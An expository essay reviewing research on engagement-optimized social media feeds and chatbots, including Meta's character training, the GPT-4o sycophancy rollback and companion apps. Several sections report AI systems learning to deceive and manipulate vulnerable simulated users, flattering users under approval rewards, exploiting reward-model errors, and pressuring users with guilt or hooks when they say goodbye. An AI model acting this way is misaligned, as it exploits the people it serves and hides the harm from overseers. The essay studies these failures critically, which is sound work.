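A person can approve of every post they see and still regret the hour they spent on them. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, asked 21 people about 1,445 social media sessions over a week. People regretted a session more the further it ran past the time they had meant to spend. This overrun predicted regret about twice as strongly as the session's length did, and length mattered much less once the researchers accounted for the overrun.

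People also regretted sessions more at night and after using a productivity app. Both results suggest that regret depends on what the session replaced, so someone might regret half an hour of clips at midnight that they would have enjoyed in the afternoon.

The main weakness is that people reported the gap after the session. Someone who already regretted the session may have underestimated how long they had meant to spend. Some participants also described losing track of time, which can make a session longer without any craving.

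Regret also varies with the kind of use. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier research by Cho and colleagues in which people rarely regretted messaging or posting but frequently regretted scrolling through feeds and following recommendations. Many of the regretted sessions had started with a purpose the person valued. These findings suggest a problem with feeds, but they don't separate the effect of engagement ranking from the effect of an endless supply of posts.

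A study by Hofmann and colleagues comes closer to measuring cravings because it asked people about their desires as they felt them. The researchers collected 7,827 reports of desires from 205 adults. Desires for media were among the most common, conflicted with people's other goals more often than most desires did, and were harder to resist than urges in many other areas. People don't always reject a desire that conflicts with another goal, but a desire they try and fail to resist is a good candidate for a craving they disown.

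### Paying people to use less and letting them set limits

The largest experiment on attempts to stop using social media is *Digital Addiction*, by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021). In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps.

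The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, compared with the control group. After the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. The researchers interpret this as habit, meaning that using an app less now makes people use it less later.

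Some participants separately received an optional tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Any change to a limit took effect only the next day, so people had to set their limits in advance. About 89 percent set limits strict enough to restrict their usual use at some point, and 78 percent still had such limits in the final weeks. The tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. People were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

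The limits people set would have cut their original use by an average of 53 minutes a day if they had kept to them strictly. Use fell by much less, mainly because most participants could "snooze" a limit to give themselves more time, in some cases only after a wait. Someone who overrides a limit they set the day before may well be acting on a craving they disown, but they may also have changed their mind for a good reason, such as a message from a friend.

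The limits reduced time on these apps, but people spent about half of the saved time on other apps on their phones. Both the limits and the payments led people to report less often that they had lost sleep or used their phones for longer than intended. Neither had a clear effect on happiness, so phone use that people don't want isn't necessarily unpleasant.

### Where the one-third estimate comes from

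Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of people's use of these apps. They define a self-control problem as using an app more than one would have chosen in advance. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. The researchers start from this figure and treat it as the direct effect of self-control problems, because they assume that the limits completely removed those problems during that time.

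Habit then magnifies the effect, because each extra minute now leads to more use later. In the model, habit builds up with use and fades over time:

Habit in the next three weeks = ρ × (current habit + current use)

A second parameter, λ, is how many minutes each unit of habit adds to daily use. The researchers estimated that ρ is about 0.30 and λ is about 1.15, based on how the effect of the payments faded from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12.

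Suppose someone permanently uses the apps for one minute a day less. Their habit eventually falls by ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), or about 0.43 units. This reduces their use by another 1.15 × 0.43 = 0.49 minutes, which weakens the habit further, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives:

Long-run effect = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31 percent of the original 153 minutes. The researchers observed about half of this reduction, and the model predicts that habit would add the other half.

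The model also predicts that the effect of the limits should have grown during the experiment as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. The 16 percent reduction is therefore the firmer figure. However, people who snoozed their limits had not fully overcome the problem, which would make the estimate too low. Most of the researchers' alternative assumptions gave larger estimates.

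Participants differed widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. It also cautions that short-video feeds have grown dramatically since 2020, and that the surveys guided people through setting limits. Offering the tool without that guidance would probably have had less effect.

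The experiment provides good evidence that many people tried to use these apps less and only partly succeeded, but less evidence about why. In the model, temptation covers anything that makes people use an app more than they had planned, including wanting, boredom and automatic checking. Participants also kept their normal feeds throughout, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra use came from engagement ranking.

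### Better recommendations on Netflix

If engagement training mostly selected things that people crave but don't like, improving it should increase viewing but not satisfaction. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment at Netflix. The experiment compared two groups among about 8.6 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept an old version of the recommender, while the other got each improvement as Netflix released it. The recommender learns from signals such as plays and thumbs ratings, which Netflix uses as evidence that people will keep subscribing.

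The improved system increased viewing time by 0.37 percent and the number of different titles people played by 1.2 percent. People also gave 0.57 percent more positive ratings and watched 1.3 percent more titles for a substantial time, such as at least half an hour or to the end.

The average title suited people about as well as before. The share of titles with a positive rating fell slightly, perhaps because people tried some they would otherwise have skipped. But they liked more titles in total, and positive ratings grew faster than viewing time. This is evidence against the idea that more engagement always means less enjoyment.

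The researchers, who all worked at Netflix, didn't ask whether people regretted the extra viewing or had tried to watch less. Someone who loved one more episode, rated it highly and was exhausted the next day would count as a success. Both groups had a recommender trained on engagement, so the experiment shows the effect of improving such a recommender, but not how it compares with one trained on something else.

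### Sleep reminders that increased late-night use

A platform's attempt to help people stop watching can also have the opposite effect. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyzed a spring 2022 campaign on a large Chinese short-video platform. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed.

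The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the group with the boosted reminders, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from people's responses to the reminders. Suppose the person in bed watches to the end of a reminder in which a favorite actress tells them to go to sleep. If the app had rarely shown them celebrity videos before, its log now contains evidence that such videos also keep them watching.

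The data fit this explanation fairly well. After the campaign, the platform recommended more videos from categories that often appeared alongside celebrity content, such as games and anime. People also became more likely to watch what it recommended in almost every category. They didn't watch more live streams, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the reminders worked like advertisements and made people fonder of the whole platform. The researchers can't completely rule out that alternative, though. The effect is also surprisingly large for a change to at most one of the roughly 400 videos that the platform shows a typical user each day.

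The experiment measured only behavior. Nobody asked users what they thought of the extra clips, which might have been more enjoyable, harder to leave, or both. The platform had decided that users should go to sleep, so the results don't show that they wanted to stop. In the American experiment, by contrast, users chose the limits, which blocked the app instead of adding another video to the feed.

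### How large the bias is, and for which content

For posts overall, there is little evidence that engagement ranking selects content users consider less worthwhile than what a chronological feed would show. Political posts are the clearest exception, especially since the ranking favored angry ones. The difference was modest and was measured on one platform at one time. There is much weaker evidence of a similar effect for unreliable news. For films and series, the Netflix ratings show no sign that more viewing meant less enjoyment.

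The evidence of a problem is stronger for how much people use these apps than for what they see on them. The limits reduced use by about a sixth, and the long-run figure could be closer to a third, with a minority of heavy users accounting for much of it. This is compatible with the good ratings for individual posts, because someone can want to see posts like every one of the 60 clips in a session and still wish they had stopped after 20. Removing the posts that people rate badly would help reduce angry political content, but it would do much less for people who stay up late using the apps.

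It is unclear how much engagement ranking contributes to this unwanted use. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people differently ranked feeds and letting everyone set time limits. If people with the engagement-ranked feed set stricter limits and overrode them more often, that would be much more direct evidence that the ranking favors cravings they don't endorse.

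## How chatbots are trained on continued conversation and approval

Because a chatbot writes its own replies, developers can steer it toward whatever keeps people talking. Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, showed one way to do this in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). They trained a reward model on signs of engagement in logged conversations. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the reward model filtered out the low-scoring ones. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 percent and raised retention by more than 30 percent.

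Chai's reward model filtered the replies without changing the chatbot that wrote them. Meta changed the chatbot itself, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes its method in unusual detail. Meta's product lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mostly for entertainment and company. Nie and colleagues' stated goal was to improve user engagement. Starting from Meta's language model Llama 3.1, they built 15 versions of the chatbot in about a year, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

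### From logged conversations to a new chatbot

Each cycle began with logs of people talking to the current version. Meta removed conversations that failed its privacy and safety checks, dropped near-duplicates and balanced the rest. At least 10 percent of the sample came from the start of conversations, because Meta considered first impressions critical. No more than 3 percent could come from any one character.

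Trained annotators then read a character's description and the conversation so far, and ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. Some chatted with the character and judged its replies as they arrived. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and sometimes rewrote weak replies.

These rankings trained the main reward model, which gives every reply a score. The difference between two scores predicts which reply annotators will prefer:

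Probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the annotators' choices. By the end of 2024, the reward model's predictions matched annotators' choices about 75 percent of the time on logged conversations and 65 percent on live ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

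Meta also trained smaller models to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart, a thumbs up or a thumbs down, write feedback, or send another message within ten minutes. Meta treated a message within that time as a sign that the reply had been engaging and satisfying.

Next, Meta had a model write several replies to a real user's message and kept the highest-scoring one as a training example if it passed a threshold. Predictions of whether the user would send another message or give a thumbs up served as additional scores. As an invented example, suppose the main reward model gives two replies to someone who has had a bad day scores of 2.6 and 2.5. If the second reply ends with a question and has an 80 percent predicted chance of getting another message, compared with 60 percent for the first, the additional score could put it ahead.

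Meta trained the chatbot to imitate the selected replies, along with examples for safety and other abilities, and made a few quick fixes. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and training made replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Meta used the annotator-based reward model for this step and did not use the predictions of what users would do.

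Annotators' preferences were therefore the main reward, and user behavior only helped select training examples. The two signals were still similar, because the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. In a small study, Nie and colleagues also found that predictions of whether a user would send another message and whether they would give a thumbs up correlated highly with the annotator-based scores.

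The training was also limited to improving the next reply, with the earlier conversation held fixed, so it never rewarded the chatbot for a remark with an effect that came ten messages later. A chatbot trained this way could still learn to end a reply with a question, but a long-term plan for keeping someone attached would be harder to learn.

### A week of engagement for each version

Meta tested each new version for seven days on randomly chosen users, typically giving the new and old versions 10 percent of traffic each. It compared them on engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which people used the characters, including people who never used them. Depth is a total for the week, such as messages sent, averaged only over people who used the characters.

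Suppose that over one week, one person in a group of four chats every day and sends 140 messages, another chats on three days and sends 20, and the other two never chat. Breadth is 10 active days out of a possible 28, or 36 percent. Depth is 160 messages divided by the two people who chatted, or 80. If the daily user sends 180 messages instead, depth rises 25 percent to 100, although only one person changed their behavior.

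The table shows how each measure changed from the previous version. The last two columns show how often a reward model rated the new version's replies above the old version's, first on users' conversations and then on those of Meta's internal testers.

| Version | Breadth (%) | Depth (%) | Preferred, users' conversations (%) | Preferred, testers' conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 | +3.5 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
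| 9 | +1.7 | +1.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| 10 | +2.1 | +3.8 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| 11 | +4.5 | +18.2 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| 12 | +0.05 | −2.9 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| 13 | +2.1 | +19.4 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| 14 | +8.8 | +11.2 | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| 15 | +0.4 | +5.0 | 55.7 | 50.3 |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions raised engagement. That is true of breadth and depth separately, but only six versions raised both, because version 8 lowered breadth and version 12 lowered depth. Four of those six (10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains on both measures.

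Some of the gains probably came from plain improvements. In version 14, which had the largest rise in breadth, the share of replies in the right language rose from 58 to 92 percent for Spanish, and from 45 to 90 percent for Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. Nie and colleagues don't say how much this contributed, but people would surely chat more with a character that stops answering them in the wrong language, even if they felt no craving to.

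Other gains are harder to interpret. In version 10, the chatbot began sending pictures users hadn't asked for, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for that version's 2.1 percent rise in breadth. The pictures may have made the chats more enjoyable, or people may have come back to see what they would get next. We can't tell which from a week of activity counts, and neither measure includes enjoyment or regret.

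### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12 was the best yet by the reward model's scores on users' conversations, winning 70.7 percent of comparisons with version 11. But engagement depth fell by a statistically significant 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited mistakes in the reward model, and that the chatbot had learned to write replies that scored well but that people didn't find more engaging. They decided to keep the win rate below 65 percent in future, and ideally near 60.

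Their own results don't fit this rule well. Versions 11 and 14 won 66.5 and 68.1 percent of comparisons on users' conversations, but they were among the most successful versions. Version 12 stands out more because its win rate was 27 points lower on testers' conversations than on users', while no other version had a gap larger than 11. Nie and colleagues also watch for such gaps, which are probably the better warning sign.

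A fall in engagement revealed the mistake in version 12. A reward model that made people crave more conversation would raise engagement instead, so the version would look like a success.

### Why Meta didn't reward user signals directly

Nie and colleagues list several reasons for keeping predictions of user behavior out of reinforcement learning:

- Users often gave no reaction to an early question about what they wanted, then pressed thumbs up on the final answer. A model trained on thumbs up therefore favored long answers over useful questions.
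- Users also tended to press it as a conversation ended, among thanks and good-nights, so the signal favored flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions varied between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model could predict reactions by recognizing the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.
- The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

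The first two problems concern thumbs up. If Meta instead rewarded a further message, the obvious shortcut would be to end every reply with a question or an offer. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* and found that some ChatGPT users read closing lines such as "Would you like me to..." as attempts to maximize engagement. These suspicions can't establish how OpenAI trained the model, and an offer of further help is often useful.

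Habits like this can also spread without being rewarded. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Closing questions could plausibly spread the same way.

The choice of which messages to train on can tilt a chatbot toward one kind of use. Longer conversations got lower scores regardless of difficulty, and choosing the messages whose replies had the lowest average scores, in order to find difficult cases, overrepresented role-play and romance fourfold. Nie and colleagues instead chose messages whose possible replies varied widely in score.

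These objections are all technical. Nie and colleagues found that user signals were noisy and easy to exploit, and they encourage more research into using them fully. Removing the noise would remove the technical case against rewarding continued conversation, but the chatbot might then learn even more efficiently from cravings that users wish they didn't have.

### Training on simulated approval

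In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what chatbots learn when the reward is approval from simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users whose approval they could win that way. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

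Such behavior would be easy to miss. If a reviewer read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users, the chance that none of them was vulnerable would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. Average ratings would hardly reveal the problem either, since the manipulated users would give good ones. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a chatbot that finds and exploits a small group of users without anyone intending it. It can't show how often this happens with real users, because the researchers decided how the simulated ones would respond.

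### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave a fuller account a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

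Changing how reward signals are weighted can make training favor flattery, even if nobody asked for it. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and approval has a weight of 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65.

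User behavior also helped OpenAI decide which version of the ChatGPT update to release. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions and tested a handful on some users. Users preferred the replies of the standout version, which employees called "HH", and were more likely to come back to it daily.

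The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people extravagantly. But OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. The company released HH because of positive signals from users and later described that decision as wrong.

Vocal users complained as soon as HH was public. One had jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. The complaints don't necessarily contradict the test results. Most people may have liked the flattery a little while a minority hated it, or people may have liked it at first and then grown tired of it.

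After withdrawing HH, OpenAI returned to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, trace GPT-4o's flattery to a broader shift toward training on user feedback. Millions of times a day, OpenAI showed ChatGPT users two replies and asked which they preferred. It then trained GPT-4o on their choices. According to Schechner and colleagues, this training accounted for much of the model's popularity. But early versions trained heavily on such choices had shown little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning.

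OpenAI released a less flattering model, GPT-5, in August 2025, and some people said they felt they had lost a friend. In early 2026, the company announced that it would retire the earlier model, GPT-4o, on February 13. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1 percent of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day, and that some were protesting the decision. Those protests are evidence that they didn't want to be rid of their attachment. In Frankfurt's terms, they look more like the willing addict than the unwilling one, if they were addicted at all.

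### How much people's choices reward agreement

OpenAI's account suggests that chatbots become sycophantic because people prefer replies that agree with them and training passes that preference on. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three public datasets of human choices between chatbot replies. They separated appropriate agreement, such as confirming a correct fact, from agreement with claims that should have been corrected.

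People slightly preferred more agreeable replies. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own messages, the preferred reply was more agreeable 28 percent of the time, less agreeable 20 percent of the time and equally agreeable the rest of the time. The gap was slightly larger in a collection of crowdworkers' choices. In a third collection, designed to capture diverse values, the two figures were nearly equal, at 15.8 and 14.3 percent. The preference was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate.

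Chatbot Arena most closely resembles ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons. When its users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable reply won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. In the collection designed to capture diverse values, the more agreeable reply lost slightly more often than it won. People may reward agreement more when they are describing an argument with their own partner.

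Repeated selection can also turn a weak preference into a strong habit. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59 percent of the time in Chatbot Arena. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are agreeable, and each round of training keeps the winner of many random pairs at that rate. If p is the current share of agreeable replies, the share after the next round is:

New share = p + 0.18 × p × (1 − p)

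The share rises from 50 to 54.5 percent after one round, and to about 87 percent after ten. Actual training is more complicated, and other rewards may counteract this increase. But this growth over repeated rounds is why OpenAI's loss of a counterweight could matter even if users preferred flattery only slightly.

Sycophancy can come from information about the user as well as from approval data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points without any further training. OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

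### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

Nie and colleagues openly pursued engagement for Meta's characters, but OpenAI describes a different aim for its general assistant. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI promised to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment.

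In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. This is the revealed-preference assumption applied to return visits instead of clicks. The inference is reasonable when someone comes back with a new spreadsheet problem, but people also came back more often to HH, the version OpenAI had to withdraw.

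Commercial pressure soon made it more important that users came back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues explain that these signals included one-click feedback, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of using such data and could now get the benefits, including a significant rise in daily users.

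This doesn't show that OpenAI abandoned its stated aim of helping people do what they came to do. A company can train on thumbs up and still check for flattery, as OpenAI said it would. But the stated aim is harder to measure than the number of daily users, which was the target OpenAI set for employees.

### Continuation, approval and return

Discussions of engaging chatbots often run together three signals that can point in different directions. Continuation is another message in the same conversation, approval is a thumbs up or a choice between replies, and return is coming back on a later day. Here is how they might look in four invented conversations:

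| Conversation | Another message within ten minutes | Thumbs up | Back the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cook converts cups to grams and gets on with the cake. | no | no | no |
| A programmer pastes in the same error for the third time. | yes | no | yes |
| Someone hears that their weak business plan is brilliant. | no | yes | yes |
| Someone keeps talking to a character at midnight, long after it stopped being fun. | yes | no | yes |

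The cook got exactly what they needed and leaves no positive signal at all. Return can't tell the other three people apart.

Approval is the closest of the three to liking, because people give it after reading the reply. In the GPT-4o episode, people who pressed thumbs up on flattery may have enjoyed it. If so, the training gave them more of something they liked but that served them badly, which is a gap between liking and endorsement. The episode is therefore good evidence that training on users' reactions can go wrong, but weaker evidence that it selects for wanting without liking.

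Continuation is probably the signal closest to wanting, at least in conversations without a task. Like a click, a further message comes before any reward it may bring, and the reply on the screen acts as the cue. Continuation means much less in work conversations, where many further messages are complaints or corrections. Meta's characters are mostly for entertainment and company, so a further message there is more likely to reflect a pull to continue, though it may also reflect enjoyment of the chat so far. A long chat is many continuations in a row, and time spent on social media followed wanting and liking about equally.

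Return is harder to classify as a sign of wanting or liking because the answer depends on how a company counts it. Someone who comes back the next day has had hours to reflect and may have a new problem to solve. Opening the app every half hour is more like the repeated checking of social media, which followed wanting much more closely than liking. If a chatbot company counted those visits instead of active days, return might be an even better measure of wanting than continuation.

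This ranking is an inference from timing and from research on social media. To test it, researchers would need to ask chatbot users two separate questions, how strongly they felt drawn to continue and how much they enjoyed the conversation, and then compare the answers with what the users did.

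## What repeated chatbot use does to liking and wanting

One large, month-long trial has come close to measuring both liking and wanting in chatbot users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, which the researchers treated as a measure of liking. Once a week, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended, which the researchers treated as a measure of wanting.

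### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

The researchers wanted to vary how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship. They could have given it written instructions, but users can talk a chatbot out of those, for instance by telling it to act more like a tool. So they changed the numbers that the model, a version of Llama 3.1, computes internally as it processes text. From thousands of paired examples of warm and impersonal replies, they derived a list of numbers called a steering vector and added it at one stage of the computation:

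Adjusted internal state = original internal state + λ × steering vector

When λ is 1, the chatbot jokes, describes feelings, claims experiences it never had and confides in the user. When λ is −1, it is formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. For comparison, they scored 100 models that companies released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the chatbot with λ at 0.28.

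They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session with a chatbot and, about a month later, answered more questions.

### What changed over four weeks

The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All the measures use a scale from 0 to 100.

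| Measure | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the 19 further sessions, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 per session, or nearly 4 points. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people growing to like the cold chatbot, and the rest from people tiring of the warm one.

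Sadness at parting, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week. It rose with both the warm and cold versions, but somewhat faster with the warm ones. For each unit of λ, the weekly rise was 0.61 points larger. The warm versions had an average λ of 0.75 and the cold ones −0.75, so the gap between them grew by about 0.9 points a week (1.5 × 0.61). Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood, especially by the warm versions.

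None of this made people measurably better off. After a month, the warm and cold groups had the same emotional health and no significant difference in social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people. Warm conversations put people in a slightly better mood at the time, but this effect shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

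At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers were about to shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned participants nothing extra. Still, 44 percent chose to do it, and they had reported much more sadness than the rest (65.6 points against 35.9). The warm versions as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because people also tended to say goodbye to the coldest version.

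### How many people wanted it more and liked it less

Averages can hide opposite changes in different people, so Kirk and colleagues estimated separate trends for each participant in liking the chatbot and in sadness at parting from it. Both rose for 45.2 percent of participants and both fell for 18.1 percent. Another 13.8 percent came to like the chatbot more while their sadness fell. The remaining 23.0 percent became sadder at parting even as they liked the chatbot less, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming.

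Much of that last figure could be coincidence. Sadness rose for 68.2 percent of all participants, and liking fell for 41.1 percent. If the two trends were independent, about 28 percent of people (0.682 × 0.411) would show both. The actual figure is lower because wanting and liking, as the researchers measured them, tended to move together. The classification also counts only the direction of each trend, so it groups someone whose liking slipped by a point over the month with someone who came to find the chatbot tedious.

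The comparison between versions is better evidence because people were randomly assigned to them. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would show the dependency pattern, which implies rates of roughly 25 and 21 percent. The difference was larger between warm chatbots discussing emotional topics and cold ones discussing policy, with one more case for every 11 people, or roughly 27 percent against 18. Real companion apps combine warmth with emotional conversation, so the second comparison is closer to how people use them.

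### Whether sadness at parting is wanting

Wanting, in Berridge's sense, is a pull that a cue sets off before the reward arrives. The trial's main measure was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Someone might agree because they felt drawn to the chatbot all week, or because they liked the conversations and were sad they had ended, as people are on the last day of a good holiday.

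The timing also gives reason to doubt that sensitization explains the rise in sadness. Sensitization should build up with repeated exposure and appear when people encounter a cue, such as the notification for the day's session. But most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, which looks more like ordinary regret at losing it.

The trial's design left little room for behavior that might have settled the matter. The researchers paid people to talk at set times and let them miss only one session a week, so nobody could show wanting by checking the chatbot every half hour. In the TikTok experiments, people at least had to work for their time on the app. Kirk and colleagues did ask whether people wished they could talk to the AI between sessions, which is closer to wanting. They combined the answers with those to a question about acting on the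 chatbot's advice, and the combined score was 2.7 points higher for the warm versions. The intention to seek AI companionship is probably best understood as a considered desire.

The results for different doses also fit poorly with a comparison to addiction. Liking, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at a λ of about 0.5, and the warmest version scored lower on all three. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that addictions usually get stronger with a larger dose. They suggest that the warmest version put people off by claiming feelings and experiences that people don't expect a machine to have. If so, wanting and liking rose and fell together as the dose changed, and any separation appeared only over time.

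Changing λ affected the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. In the researchers' own tests, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9 percent at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6 percent at 1.5, so people may have been responding partly to flattery.

The comparison between a month of use and a single session is also weak. The odds that someone said goodbye were about twice as high after a month, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may be keener on chatbots to begin with, and the 9 percent who dropped out may have been the least attached. The differences between warm and cold versions don't have this problem. It is also suggestive that warmth raised the intention to seek companionship after a month of use, while a single session had no significant effect a month later.

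The trial therefore gives good evidence that a warm chatbot leaves people sadder to lose it and more inclined to seek AI company, without improving their health, but only weak evidence that wanting grows while liking falls. For developers, it may matter more that the first impression fades, because they usually collect people's preferences from single conversations, when warmth looks best. Warmth's advantage would look almost three times as large to a company that tested these chatbots on the first day as to one that waited until the twentieth session.

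### Chatbots that answer a goodbye with a hook

Kirk and colleagues scheduled each conversation, so they couldn't test what makes people stay when they are free to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* by examining how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye.

In one study, a language model played the user on six popular chatbot apps. After four exchanges, it said something like "I think I'll log off now". Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to these goodbyes used emotional pressure. Some told the user they were leaving too soon, some pleaded, and some offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the character had just taken. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz and 13.5 percent on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, used no emotional pressure in 200 tries.

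The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Everyone then had to say goodbye, after which they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. When Jessie replied with a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When Jessie replied that she wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Pleading, guilt-tripping and pretending to grab the user's arm also kept people longer, but less effectively.

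In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity from 52 to 68 points out of 100 among those who had chatted for 15 minutes. Enjoyment was rated 57 with the hook and 58 without it, so it doesn't explain the extra messages. Results were similar among people who had chatted for only five minutes.

When Jessie used the other tactics, such as pleading or grabbing, some people wrote back because they were annoyed, and many did so to be polite. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them people repeated that they were leaving.

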